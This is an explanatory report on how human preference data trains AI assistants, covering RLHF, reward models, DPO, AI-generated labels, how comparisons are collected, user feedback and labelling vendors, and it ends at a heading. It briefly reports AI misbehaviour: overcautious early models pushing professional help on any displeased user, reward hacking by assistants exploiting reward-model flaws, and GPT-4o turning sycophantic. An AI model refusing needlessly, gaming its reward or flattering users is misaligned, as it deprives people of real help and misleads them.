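# Human Preference Data in the Training of AI Assistants: Contractors, AI-Generated Labels and Disclosure

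## What is human preference data, and what does it do in training?

Human preference data are records of people's judgments about which of two or more responses to the same prompt is better. AI companies use them to turn language models into assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Paid contractors, called labellers, make many of the judgments used in training, and AI models make a growing share.

A single record, or comparison, consists only of a prompt, two responses and a person's choice between them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) takes its running example from PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries talked to 21 language models. One person asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL, an older model, answered "Jacob Zuma", who had left office in 2018. GPT-4 answered that the president was Cyril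 Ramaphosa as of its last update, and added that such things change and a recent source would be worth checking. The person preferred GPT-4's answer, but the comparison doesn't record why. The reason may have been the correct name, the full sentence or the note of caution, and only a large number of other comparisons can separate those explanations.

### Why people choose answers instead of writing them

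Developers first train a model to predict the next word across an enormous quantity of text, a stage called pre-training. The model learns language and a good deal of knowledge, but it only continues whatever text it receives. Post-training turns it into an assistant that follows instructions. This usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which people or stronger models write good responses to a range of prompts and the developer trains the model to imitate them. Comparisons between responses normally come next. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, says in its policy on training data that, at this stage, the model generates several responses to a prompt and human reviewers evaluate them for quality, helpfulness, safety and accuracy.

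Developers go from collecting example answers to collecting choices between two answers mainly because people can recognise good work that they could not produce, even though a written answer contains far more information than a choice. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) built the method on this difference in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They wanted a simulated robot to do a backflip, but it is hard to write a scoring rule for one and harder still to move the joints by hand. So they showed people pairs of video clips, one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. Contractors in these experiments needed three to five seconds per choice, and about an hour of feedback was enough for the backflip. *Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's online textbook, gives the same reason for using preferences with language models, since telling a good answer from a bad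 one is far easier than writing a good one.

Meta's researchers initially preferred written examples but reached a similar view in *Llama 2* (2023). They found that even proficient labellers write unevenly, and that a model imitating them learns from their bad answers as well as their good ones and can write no better than the best labeller. When they checked 180 examples by hand, the model's answers were often as good as the labellers'. They stopped at 27,540 written examples and focused on comparisons, eventually collecting about 1.4 million. However, the hand check was small, and Meta's further suggestion that comparisons can make a model better than its best human writers is a conjecture, since no experiment isolated that effect.

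*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports a more direct test, which OpenAI ran on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Labellers compared InstructGPT with a model of the same size that had learned from example answers alone, and they preferred InstructGPT's responses about 73% of the time. A separate group of labellers, who had supplied no training data, favoured InstructGPT over the original GPT-3 about as often as the first group did, which suggests that the model had not simply learned the tastes of the people grading it.

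The drawback of this convenience is that a choice is only relative. Lambert points out that the chosen answer need not be correct. If both models had named Zuma, one of the two responses could still have been chosen.

### RLHF step by step

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard procedure for using such choices to improve an assistant. InstructGPT is still the clearest worked example, partly because OpenAI published the numbers.

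The developer samples responses by running the model several times on each prompt. Models pick their words partly at random, so the responses differ. OpenAI used about 33,000 prompts at this step, some from customers trying out an earlier version of the model and some from labellers.

To collect preference data, OpenAI had labellers rank between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of $K$ responses contains $K(K-1)/2$ comparisons, so four responses give 6 and nine give 36. Those 36 comparisons are far from independent because they involve the same nine responses. When the researchers shuffled all the comparisons together, the model trained on them overfitted in a single pass, so they had to process each prompt's comparisons as one unit.

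**Train a reward model.** Reinforcement learning needs a verdict on far more responses than anyone could pay people to read. The developer therefore trains a second model, the reward model, to predict what the labellers would choose. It starts as a copy of a language model, with the part that picks the next word swapped for one that outputs a single number, the score. Most developers connect scores to choices with a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If response A has score $r_A$ and response B has score $r_B$, then

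$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.4. Since $\sigma(1.2 - 0.4) = 0.69$, the model predicts that a labeller will choose A 69% of the time. If the labeller chose A, the training loss for this comparison is $-\ln 0.69 = 0.37$. If the labeller chose B, it is $-\ln 0.31 = 1.17$. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce its average loss over all comparisons. Each comparison pushes on the score difference with a strength equal to the probability the model gave to the rejected response, which is 0.31 if the labeller chose A and 0.69 if the labeller chose B, so the choices the model rated least likely move the scores most.

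Christiano and colleagues liken this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' points predicts who will win. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same 69% because only the gap matters. A score of 1.2 therefore means nothing by itself, and OpenAI had to choose a zero point, which it did by setting the average score of the labellers' own written answers to 0.

The formula assumes that every response to a prompt has one position on a single scale, and that every labeller judges by that scale. Liu and colleagues warn that real labellers differ in expertise, attention and values, and that ignoring this can bias the scores. The formula also implies that the chance of a mistake falls towards zero as the gap between two responses grows. Christiano and colleagues thought people make mistakes at a roughly constant rate however obvious the answer, so they assumed a 10% chance that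 any given choice was random. In the example above, that lowers the prediction from 69% to 67%, and it caps all predictions at 95%.

Reward models predict individual choices only moderately well. OpenAI's were right about 72% of the time for labellers whose choices they were trained on and 70% for other labellers, which is close to how often two labellers agreed with each other. Accuracy also depends on how clear the preference is. Meta's helpfulness model in *Llama 2* picked the preferred response in 81% of pairs where the labeller had called one response significantly better, but in only 55% of pairs where the difference was negligible or the labeller was unsure. Meta's researchers argue that the clear-cut pairs matter most for improving the assistant, which seems reasonable, but the reward model is little help when the responses are close in quality.

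**Train the assistant against the scores.** OpenAI used another 31,000 prompts here, with no human labels attached. The assistant responds, the reward model scores the response, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. (OpenAI used proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, which limits the size of each update.) The quantity that training tries to raise is, leaving aside an optional term,

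$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability the assistant gives that response, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability the model gave it before this stage. The second term penalizes drift from the starting model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

The penalty is needed because the reward model is reliable only on text similar to what it learned from. Without the penalty, training tends to find responses that the reward model overrates. Liu and colleagues list the usual symptoms of this "reward hacking" as repetition, wordiness and an exaggerated style, all of which can score well even though people dislike them. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that larger and more capable assistants exploit flaws in the reward model more, particularly when the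 reward model is smaller than the assistant. NVIDIA's researchers responded by building a reward model from Ultra itself.

Developers then repeat the cycle. As the assistant improves, its responses become less like those in the original comparisons, and the reward model's accuracy drops. Meta collected new comparisons in weekly batches, using its latest models to write the responses, and trained five successive RLHF versions of the Llama 2 assistant. Comparisons between responses from the model in training, or from a closely related model, are called on-policy data. The need for this data is one reason a company cannot buy one large dataset and reuse it indefinitely.

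### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) gets from comparisons to a trained assistant without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began with the penalised objective above, whose ideal solution has a known form: multiply the starting model's probability for each response by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescale so that the probabilities sum to 1. Solving that for the score gives $r = \beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Since the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, the extra term cancels. What remains is a loss that applies to the assistant directly, with $y_w$ for the chosen response and $y_l$ for the rejected one:

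$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, and training has so far doubled the probability of the chosen response and halved that of the rejected one. The implied score gap is $0.1 \times \ln 4 = 0.14$ and the loss is 0.63, down from 0.69 at the start, so training still pushes strongly to widen the gap. In experiments on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as RLHF with PPO. DPO takes less computation and engineering, but it needs the same kind of comparisons, so it doesn't reduce labelling. It also learns from a fixed set of responses, whereas RLHF keeps scoring new ones. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for post-training, uses reinforcement learning instead of DPO for that reason.

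### AI-written prompts, AI-written responses and AI labels

A comparison has a prompt, responses and a label, and an AI model can supply any of them. People often don't distinguish which part the model supplied, especially when they use the term "synthetic data", which covers anything an AI model wrote or labelled.

The responses people judge have usually been AI-written, from the beginning. Preference data is meant to correct the model's own behaviour, so people need to judge its own output. A dataset of purely human labels therefore consists mostly of machine-written text. In one partial exception, described in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta had labellers improve some of the winning responses, either by editing them or by giving the model feedback. This produced a three-way ranking, with the edited response first, the chosen response second and the rejected response third.

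AI models can also write the prompts used in training. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a model that writes analyst-style questions from companies' financial filings, for use in training on financial tasks. Using such prompts affects which subjects the assistant is trained on, but doesn't determine who or what judges its answers.

An AI label is a judgment that an AI model makes in place of a person. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, the best-known early example, a model generates two responses and an AI judge picks the better one according to written principles. Using AI labels instead of human ones in RLHF is called RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback). A reward model's scores are also automatic, but they differ from AI labels because they are predictions based on the human or AI labels the model was trained on.

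Some labels come from neither a person nor an AI judge. Lambert describes pairs of responses to a maths problem in which the correct solution is chosen and the incorrect one is rejected. In another of his examples, a developer asks a model twice for a poem about a goldfish, but only once tells it to start every sentence with the letter g. The poem written with that instruction becomes the chosen response, and nobody has to read either poem.

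| Data | Who wrote the prompts | Who wrote the responses | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Participants | 21 language models | Participants |
| InstructGPT, example answers | Customers and labellers | Labellers | No comparison |
| InstructGPT, comparisons | Customers and labellers | OpenAI's models | Labellers |
| Llama 2, comparisons | Labellers | Variants of Meta's model | Labellers |
| Rufus-Air, RLHF stage | Taken from an existing public dataset | The model in training | An existing reward model |

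The last row shows that a training stage can be called RLHF even when nobody collects new human judgments for it. The *Rufus-Air* team took its prompts from HH-RLHF, a well-known set of human-labelled comparisons, but did not use the responses or the human labels at this stage. Every reward came from a downloadable reward model. The team states this openly, and calling such a stage RLHF is common usage.

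### Where comparisons stand in current training

Post-training now also uses rewards that don't come from comparisons. In mathematics and programming, software can often check an answer against a known solution or run code against tests, so no one needs to judge which response is preferable. For open-ended work, developers increasingly use rubrics, which are written lists of criteria. As *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) explains, an AI judge assesses a response on each criterion and the results are combined into one score, so training depends heavily on the quality of the judge. Training on rewards from automatic checks or rubrics is now a standard stage, according to *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026). Surge AI supplied the task datasets for that study, so experts also contribute to training by building tasks, without comparing responses.

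NVIDIA's recipe for *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* gives some idea of the balance between the two kinds of reward. The larger model, Super, goes through a stage of reinforcement learning in which either an automatic checker or a reward model scores each response. NVIDIA then trains several specialist models and distils them into one. The chat specialist learns mainly through RLHF, partly on newly collected preference data, and it supplied the training signal for 20% of the prompts in the first round of distillation and 30% in the second. Even in chat the two methods have started to merge, because the reward model compares each response with a fixed one from another company's model and averages its scores over a set of rubrics.

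Automatic checks seem unlikely to replace comparisons entirely. Liu and colleagues regard the two as complements, since a checker can confirm that an answer is correct but cannot assess its tone, its tact or whether it helped the person who asked.

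## How is a comparison between two responses collected?

Developers collect comparisons in a cycle. They choose prompts, sample responses, instruct labellers, record the labellers' choices, retrain the model on them and start again with the improved model. *Towards Comprehensive Preference Data Collection for Reward Modeling* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2025) divides the work before retraining into four steps: collecting prompts, generating responses, filtering the responses and labelling those that remain. Developers have made different choices at each step, and these choices affect what the assistant learns.

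Four collections show the range of methods. The three older ones are OpenAI's for InstructGPT, run by Ouyang and colleagues, Meta's for *Llama 2*, and Anthropic's, which produced the HH-RLHF dataset. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) described Anthropic's in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The newest is NVIDIA's, which was built for public use. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) published its labelling guidelines along with the data in *HelpSteer3-Preference*.

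| Collection | Labellers | Size | What a labeller did |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | About 40 | Rankings for 33,207 training prompts | Scored 4 to 9 responses one by one, then ranked them |
| Anthropic (2022) | About 30 regulars and a larger occasional group | About 162,000 comparisons | Chatted with a model and chose between two responses at every turn |
| Llama 2 (2023) | A team that grew over 14 weekly batches | 1,418,091 comparisons | Wrote a prompt, chose between two responses and marked how much better the choice was |
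| HelpSteer3-Preference (2025) | More than 6,400 | 40,476 comparisons, with 3 to 5 labellers on each | Read an existing conversation and compared two possible next responses |

The InstructGPT figure is the number of prompts. Each ranking yields 6 to 36 comparisons, so the training set held roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million comparisons. For Llama 2, Meta published the size of every batch but not the number of annotators.

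Each labeller now does much less of the work. An InstructGPT labeller ranked responses to more than 800 training prompts on average, and about 20 people produced roughly 80% of Anthropic's early data. In NVIDIA's HelpSteer3-Preference, each person made only 20 to 30 judgments on average. NVIDIA also used specialist labellers for science, code and 13 languages other than English, whereas more than 96% of InstructGPT's data was in English.

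### Choosing the prompts

Prompts can come from labellers, customers or stored conversations. When labellers write them, the developer controls what they cover. Meta asked its labellers for fairly simple prompts at first, and later for more complex ones that would teach Llama 2 new skills. OpenAI needed labellers to write prompts at the beginning because customers seldom gave the original GPT-3 plain instructions. It asked them for tasks of their choice, instructions with worked examples, and tasks based on the uses people had described when they joined its waiting list.

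Once customers could try an early version of InstructGPT, their prompts gave better evidence of what people wanted. Customers wrote about 80% of the prompts in the training rankings. OpenAI removed near-duplicates and personal information, and took at most 200 prompts from each user. NVIDIA later used two public collections of real chats, ShareGPT and WildChat, and sampled them to cover a range of languages, topics and difficulty levels. It left out unsafe requests and requests for medical, legal or financial advice, so a model can learn little from its data about when to refuse.

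A company with a popular product can draw on its users' conversations. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta improved the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger over 15 versions of the model, starting in January 2024. Meta removed conversations that failed privacy or safety checks, pruned near-identical prompts, and then balanced the rest so that at least 10% of the sample were first turns of a conversation and no character supplied more than 3%.

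The developer also has to decide whether the person who writes a prompt should judge the responses. At Anthropic and for Llama 2, the same person did both. That person knows what they meant, whereas OpenAI's labellers were mostly judging strangers' prompts and had to infer the intention. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that labellers could get this wrong, and told them to skip very unclear prompts. But people who have just stated an opinion may favour the response that agrees with it. Lambert credits the researcher John Schulman with asking whether someone else should judge, to avoid training the model to flatter. Nobody has settled this question. Separating the two jobs also more or less rules out live chat, because the conversation can't continue until someone has chosen a response.

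### Sampling the responses

The responses to a prompt have to differ enough for the choice to be informative. Meta took its two responses from different variants of the Llama 2 assistant and varied the temperature, which controls how random the output is. Anthropic ran several versions of its model at once, partly because RLHF makes a model's responses more alike. For its second set of data, Anthropic usually used a reward model to pick each response from 16 attempts, so labellers compared better responses than the model would normally write.

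OpenAI showed labellers four to nine responses at a time to speed up collection, since a labeller can supply dozens of comparisons after reading the prompt once. Meta preferred pairs because they let it collect a wider variety of prompts. *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025) reports that most later developers also train only on pairs. This seems sensible because the comparisons in one long ranking overlap heavily.

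Some developers now filter the pairs as well. Nie and colleagues drop pairs in which the two responses differ too much in length or number of emoji. The longer response may well be better, but a reward model trained on too many such pairs can learn to reward length itself.

### Writing the instructions

Anthropic mostly let labellers decide what counted as helpful or harmful. Bai and colleagues hoped that a large and varied dataset would be as valuable as a smaller one with stricter checks. They did give labellers examples, such as a request for the price of a flight from Dallas to Atlanta. A reply of exactly $317 was terrible, because the model had no access to fares. Admitting that it couldn't search the internet was good, but adding a rough estimate of a few hundred dollars was more helpful. Anthropic also told labellers that "lying isn't helpful", but labellers often preferred responses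 with broken web links.

NVIDIA's guidelines are much stricter. Labellers score each response from 1 to 5 for correctness, clarity, complexity of language, length and overall helpfulness. Then they compare the two responses, giving most weight to helpfulness and then to correctness. They judge mistakes by how serious they are, not by how many there are. In NVIDIA's example, a user asks who won the Euro 2024 football tournament. One response correctly names Spain but gets the date and the city wrong. The other gets the date and the city right but names England. The first is better, despite having more errors, because the user asked about the winner. If two responses seem tied, labellers should slightly prefer the shorter one. They also write a justification of 10 to 50 words. They may search the internet but may not use AI tools.

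Instructions also determine which goal takes priority when two conflict. OpenAI told labellers to put helpfulness first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first when testing the finished model. Meta and Anthropic avoided some of this conflict by collecting helpfulness and safety data separately. In Meta's safety data, the preferred response was safe and the other was not in 18% of comparisons, both were safe in 47%, and neither was in 35%. Meta left out every comparison in which the labeller preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, on the assumption that people would also find safer responses better.

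### One response or a whole conversation

A labeller can either judge the last response in a finished conversation, or chat with the model and judge its responses as they go. Meta uses both methods for its AI characters. Finished conversations can come from real users, and several people can judge the same one. NVIDIA's labellers worked this way and judged only the last response.

Live chat yields a comparison at every turn, about four per conversation at Anthropic, and lets the labeller react to what the model writes. However, the labellers' choices are harder to check. Researchers usually give several labellers the same items, including some the researchers have already labelled, and look for people whose answers stand out. Anthropic's labellers each had different conversations with models that kept changing, so Bai and colleagues spot-checked the quality of the labellers' writing and did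 not filter labellers by their choices.

The chosen response normally becomes part of the conversation, so each choice affects what the model sees next. This caused a problem in Anthropic's safety data. Labellers tried to provoke harmful behaviour and chose the *more* harmful response at every turn, to explore how badly the model might behave. Training then treated the other response as the better one, but the conversations kept getting worse, and the data contained few examples of a thoughtful reply to a dangerous request. Models from an earlier stage of the project gave exaggerated responses to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending professional help to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues partly fixed this by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts, and they advised others to have labellers mostly choose the better response.

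When Meta compares two versions of its characters, it continues the conversation with one of the two responses chosen at random, regardless of which one the labeller preferred. Otherwise the conversation history could come to favour one version.

### Rankings and ratings

A ranking puts responses in order, while a rating gives each response a score of its own. Ratings can show that both responses are bad, which a simple choice between them can't. They also make it easy to form new pairs. UltraFeedback, a 2023 dataset, and datasets derived from it pair the highest-rated response to a prompt with a lower-rated one picked at random. Rankings, however, don't require labellers to share an idea of what a 4 out of 5 means. Lambert writes that developers usually train on rankings and keep ratings as extra information. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's labellers gave every response a score from 1 to 7, answered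 yes-or-no questions about problems such as violent content, and then ranked all the responses to the prompt.

Dsouza and Kovatchev found no evidence that rankings are more reliable than ratings, though many researchers assume they are. Using 720 pairs of responses from Anthropic's data, they had 33 annotators rate responses one at a time and also choose between the two in each pair. Annotators agreed with each other about equally well in both formats. But the preference implied by a person's ratings exactly matched that person's direct choice in only 60% of cases when "no preference" counted as a separate answer, and in 88% when it was treated as compatible with either choice. The annotators were recruited through a graduate course and had deliberately vague instructions, so trained labellers might be more consistent. Still, it seems risky to treat ratings and choices as interchangeable.

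### Ties and strength of preference

Most scales also record how strongly the labeller prefers one response. A 5-point scale runs from "A is much better" to "B is much better", with a tie in the middle. An 8-point scale, like Anthropic's, has four strengths on each side and no option for a tie. Llama 2's labellers had to choose a response and then mark it as significantly better, better, slightly better, or "negligibly better / unsure". NVIDIA's scale has three strengths on each side, plus an option for pairs in which neither response is valid.

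Allowing ties means people don't have to make a choice that may be random. But it also lets them skip a difficult decision, and the Bradley-Terry formula has no outcome for a tie. OpenAI encouraged ties between responses of similar quality. The other three developers officially forbade them, but each had something similar in practice. Anthropic told labellers to use the middle buttons when two responses were equally good, and then dropped every comparison with the weakest strength of preference. Meta's "unsure" option is close to a tie. NVIDIA gets ties by averaging. If three labellers answer +1, −1 and +1, the average is 0.33, which rounds to 0, and NVIDIA doesn't train its reward models on that pair.

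Before averaging the judgments, NVIDIA keeps the three that agree most and discards the pair if even those differ by more than two points. It also discards a pair if any labeller thought neither response was valid. These rules remove careless work, but they probably also remove some prompts on which reasonable people disagree.

Developers often ignore strength during training. Anthropic treated all its remaining comparisons as equal. Meta built strength into the reward model's loss by subtracting a margin $m$ from the gap between the scores of the chosen response, $r_c$, and the rejected response, $r_r$:

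$$-\log \sigma(r_c - r_r - m)$$

In one version, $m$ was 1 for "significantly better", 2/3 for "better", 1/3 for "slightly better" and 0 for the weakest label. In the earlier example, the chosen response has a score of 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4, so the loss without a margin is 0.37. If the labeller called the chosen response significantly better, the loss becomes $-\ln \sigma(-0.2) = 0.80$, so training pushes the scores further apart. Adding the margin raised accuracy modestly, from 79.1% to 80.4% on the clearest pairs and from 62.5% to 63.0% overall. A margin three times as large helped slightly more on the clearest pairs but slightly reduced accuracy on the closest ones.

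Preference strength is also hard to compare between groups of labellers. In HelpSteer3-Preference, the company that labelled general, science and code prompts mostly delivered clear preferences, while the company that labelled multilingual prompts delivered many more weak ones. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first company trained its staff to give stronger judgments, but they note that the multilingual prompts may also have been easier, which would have made the responses more similar.

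### Why collection runs in rounds

Developers prefer on-policy data because a reward model loses accuracy as the assistant improves. For example, if the first model's responses ranged from poor to decent, the reward model was trained on few good or excellent ones, but it now has to distinguish good from excellent. Developers couldn't have collected comparisons between such responses earlier, because the model that writes them didn't exist yet.

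Bai and colleagues tested whether fresh comparisons help by training two assistants with the same settings and about 44,000 comparisons each. For one, all the comparisons came from the starting model. For the other, they came in equal parts from the starting model, from responses that a reward model had picked out, and from a series of assistants that Anthropic had updated roughly weekly. Labellers clearly preferred the second assistant. This is good evidence for collecting comparisons in rounds, but freshness may not explain the whole gain, because the second dataset was also more varied and Bai and colleagues think the labellers probably improved during the project.

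Each round of comparisons is harder to label than the one before. Anthropic's final reward model predicted 74% of choices between responses from the starting model, 70% of those between responses selected by a reward model, and 67% of those between responses from the updated assistants. Meta's labellers marked more and more pairs as negligibly different as Llama 2 improved. Meta's batches still grew from 5,561 comparisons to 249,356, because it added labellers and they became faster.

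*CharacterFlywheel* describes what happened when Meta trained one version of its characters too far between rounds. Meta checks each new version by measuring how often its reward model rates the new version's responses above the old one's. For version 12, this figure was 70.7% on prompts from users, above the usual 50% to 65%, but only 43.7% on prompts from internal testing. With real users, version 12 lowered a measure of engagement among active users by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues concluded that the model had overfitted to the reward model. They now aim for about 60% and treat anything above 65% as a warning.

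Collecting comparisons in rounds is still the standard remedy, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends it for responses that have drifted from the reward model's training data. People no longer have to label everything in each round, however. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes eight rounds in which people labelled a "gold" set under a strict protocol and AI models, guided by human preferences, labelled a "silver" set. The researchers trained a reward model on the silver set, tested it on the gold set, and chose new pairs similar to those it had judged wrongly. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) proposes updating the reward model with comparisons between responses from the newest version of the assistant and the previous one, so that the reward model keeps up with the assistant's changes.

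On-policy data isn't strictly necessary. NVIDIA took its responses from 17 existing models, and in 2025 the resulting reward models beat the previous best by about 10 percentage points on two standard tests. Meta found that adding public datasets to its own did no harm. Lambert considers on-policy data important but says the need for it is not well documented. A company training its own assistant probably gains from comparing its current model's responses, while a public dataset has to be useful for models its makers have never seen.

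### The six-week delivery cycle

Because of these rounds, buying comparisons is more like hiring a team for a project than buying a finished dataset. Lambert describes a typical smaller contract as lasting six weeks, with a delivery every week. The buyer and the vendor first agree on detailed instructions. In the early weeks they find out where labellers misunderstand the instructions or the instructions are wrong, and the buyer expects to discard a larger share of these batches than of later ones. By the fourth or fifth week the data should be visibly improving the model, and the buyer hopes for the biggest gains from the last deliveries.

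This only works if the buyer can train on each batch as it arrives, so the training code and evaluations have to be ready before the first delivery. A team that isn't ready can spend the final weeks on comparisons between responses from a model it doesn't trust. Postponing is also difficult because vendors schedule their labellers weeks or months ahead, especially for mathematics and programming. Lambert suspects that developers never use much of the data they buy. Written example answers are less urgent because their value doesn't depend on which version of the model is current.

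### Choices made by product users

The people who use an assistant also judge its responses. They click thumbs up or thumbs down, react with an emoji, or choose between two answers shown side by side. Some companies train on these judgments, and others use them only to compare models. OpenAI uses them for both training and comparison. Before releasing a new model, it gives the model to a small number of users and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their side-by-side choices and how they use the model.

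Users know what they wanted, and they give feedback for free. Tahaei (2026) argues in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* that user feedback can be cheap, plentiful and representative. But the study, a collaboration with eBay, found that current feedback tools are often hard to find, use unclear terms and are designed with little thought for what users get out of them.

Few users give feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) reports that only about 0.1% of the Meta AI chatbot's messages received a "love" reaction. Such a reaction rates a single response, so it isn't a comparison. Meta's researchers trained a model to predict the chance that a response would get one, and used the prediction as a reward. The model sometimes penalised appropriate refusals, because users seldom react to a refusal with "love". The researchers therefore combined it with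 a second reward model, trained on expert annotators' comparisons, and a third that penalised harmful responses.

Meta made a similar division in its work on AI characters. Nie and colleagues tried five signals from users: continuing the conversation within ten minutes, a love reaction, a thumbs up, a thumbs down and written feedback. Only continuing and thumbs up were reliable enough to keep, and Meta used them only to help select training examples. It kept paid labellers' choices as the main reward because user signals were still noisy after heavy filtering, whereas it could control what labellers judged and how. It did this even though the product's stated goal was engagement and there were millions of conversations to learn from.

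An April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, shows the danger of relying too much on user feedback. According to OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy*, the update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an extra reward. The model became excessively flattering, and OpenAI withdrew the update. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. In a statement quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the company also admitted that the changes had weakened its main reward signal. The thumbs data may not have been the only cause. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI thought each change might have contributed.

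A developer can also pay reviewers to judge responses to real users' prompts. OpenAI does this with ChatGPT, according to *Hàng trăm người được thuê đánh giá hội thoại trên ChatGPT*, an account in the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Gia Lai of a 2026 investigation by the technology site 404 Media. Reviewers read a user's request, work out what the person wanted and score ChatGPT's responses from 1 to 7, the same range used for InstructGPT. They mark down mechanical prose, misplaced emoji, excessive flattery and any suggestion that ChatGPT has human experiences. OpenAI often updates the guidelines, and one reviewer found some of the requirements hard to reconcile.

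## Who does the comparing, and on what terms?

AI developers rarely employ labellers. They buy the work from data vendors, which recruit people, run the labelling software and deliver the finished labels. *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, by Silva for SOMO, a Dutch group that investigates multinational companies, traces this supply chain from public sources. It finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia use at least 30 vendors between them, and that Amazon alone seems to use 18. The count covers vendors for all kinds of data work, including labelling for self-driving cars, so some may never handle comparisons.

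Some vendors, such as Appen and TELUS Digital, are outsourcing firms that employ or contract staff to work for a client. Others, such as Mercor and Scale AI, are online platforms that offer projects or single tasks to a large pool of freelancers.

Vendors often depend on one or two clients, and a large client has many vendors to choose from. Google supplied about 30% of Appen's revenue when it ended their contract in 2024. A year earlier, American labellers on that contract had won a pay rise from $10 to $14.50 an hour. Google said it was moving the work to new suppliers for efficiency, and the timing alone doesn't show that the pay rise was the reason. The gap between NVIDIA's two vendors in HelpSteer3-Preference suggests that changing vendors may also change the labels.

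Vendors also write some of the instructions, and the developer may not know about them. According to Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites*, Business Insider found a Surge AI spreadsheet in an open Google Drive folder. It listed the websites that people writing prompts and answers for Claude's RLHF stage could and couldn't use. More than 120 were allowed, including those of Harvard, Bloomberg and the Mayo Clinic, and more than 50 were banned, including those of the New York Times, the Wall Street Journal, Reddit, Stanford University and the academic publisher Wiley. Anthropic said it didn't know about the list, which Surge had reportedly drawn up by itself. Copyright is the most likely reason for the bans, and Reddit had recently sued Anthropic, but copyright doesn't obviously explain the ban on Stanford. The list could have affected which claims labellers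 were able to verify, but there is no evidence on whether it did.

### Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor

Scale AI runs Outlier, a platform with more than 900,000 freelancers, according to The Straits Times' *Privacy group files complaints against Scale AI over alleged worker surveillance* (2026). In June 2025 Meta agreed to buy 49% of Scale for $14.3 billion. Google soon announced it would stop working with Scale, reportedly to keep its plans and data away from Meta, and other customers followed. News reports in October 2026 still named Google and OpenAI as clients, so it is unclear who Scale's customers are now. In 2026 Scale also cut dozens of jobs from the team that serves major AI developers, according to Livemint's *Scale AI layoffs*. The company said it was still investing in that business and restructuring the team to suit customers' changing needs.

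Surge AI runs the platform DataAnnotation. The leaked spreadsheet connects the company with Anthropic. Surge AI also supplied the expert-built tasks that NVIDIA used to train Nemotron 3.5 Super. The company's size is harder to establish than that of its two main rivals.

Mercor has grown fastest. Three 19-year-olds founded it in 2023 as a hiring platform, and it moved into training data after AI developers kept asking it to find experts. In July 2026 its chief executive, Brendan Foody, announced revenue at an annual rate of $2 billion, twice the rate of four months earlier. OpenAI and Anthropic were still customers then, according to Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's reporting. Meta had suspended its work with Mercor indefinitely after a security breach in March. In November Mercor raised $750 million at a valuation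 of $20 billion, according to CNA's *AI training startup Mercor valued at $20 billion in latest funding round* (2026).

Vendors' headline numbers are a poor measure of how many people are working. Mercor says it has more than 5 million experts in its network, but that only about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. The weekly figure appears in 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese translation of Josh Dzieza's investigation for The Verge and New York Magazine. A large pool also helps a vendor win business. The Pulitzer Center found that another platform, Mindrift, advertised more than 5,770 jobs in four months without promising any work, and argued that companies like it use their recruits as collateral when they bid for contracts.

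### From picking answers to writing rubrics

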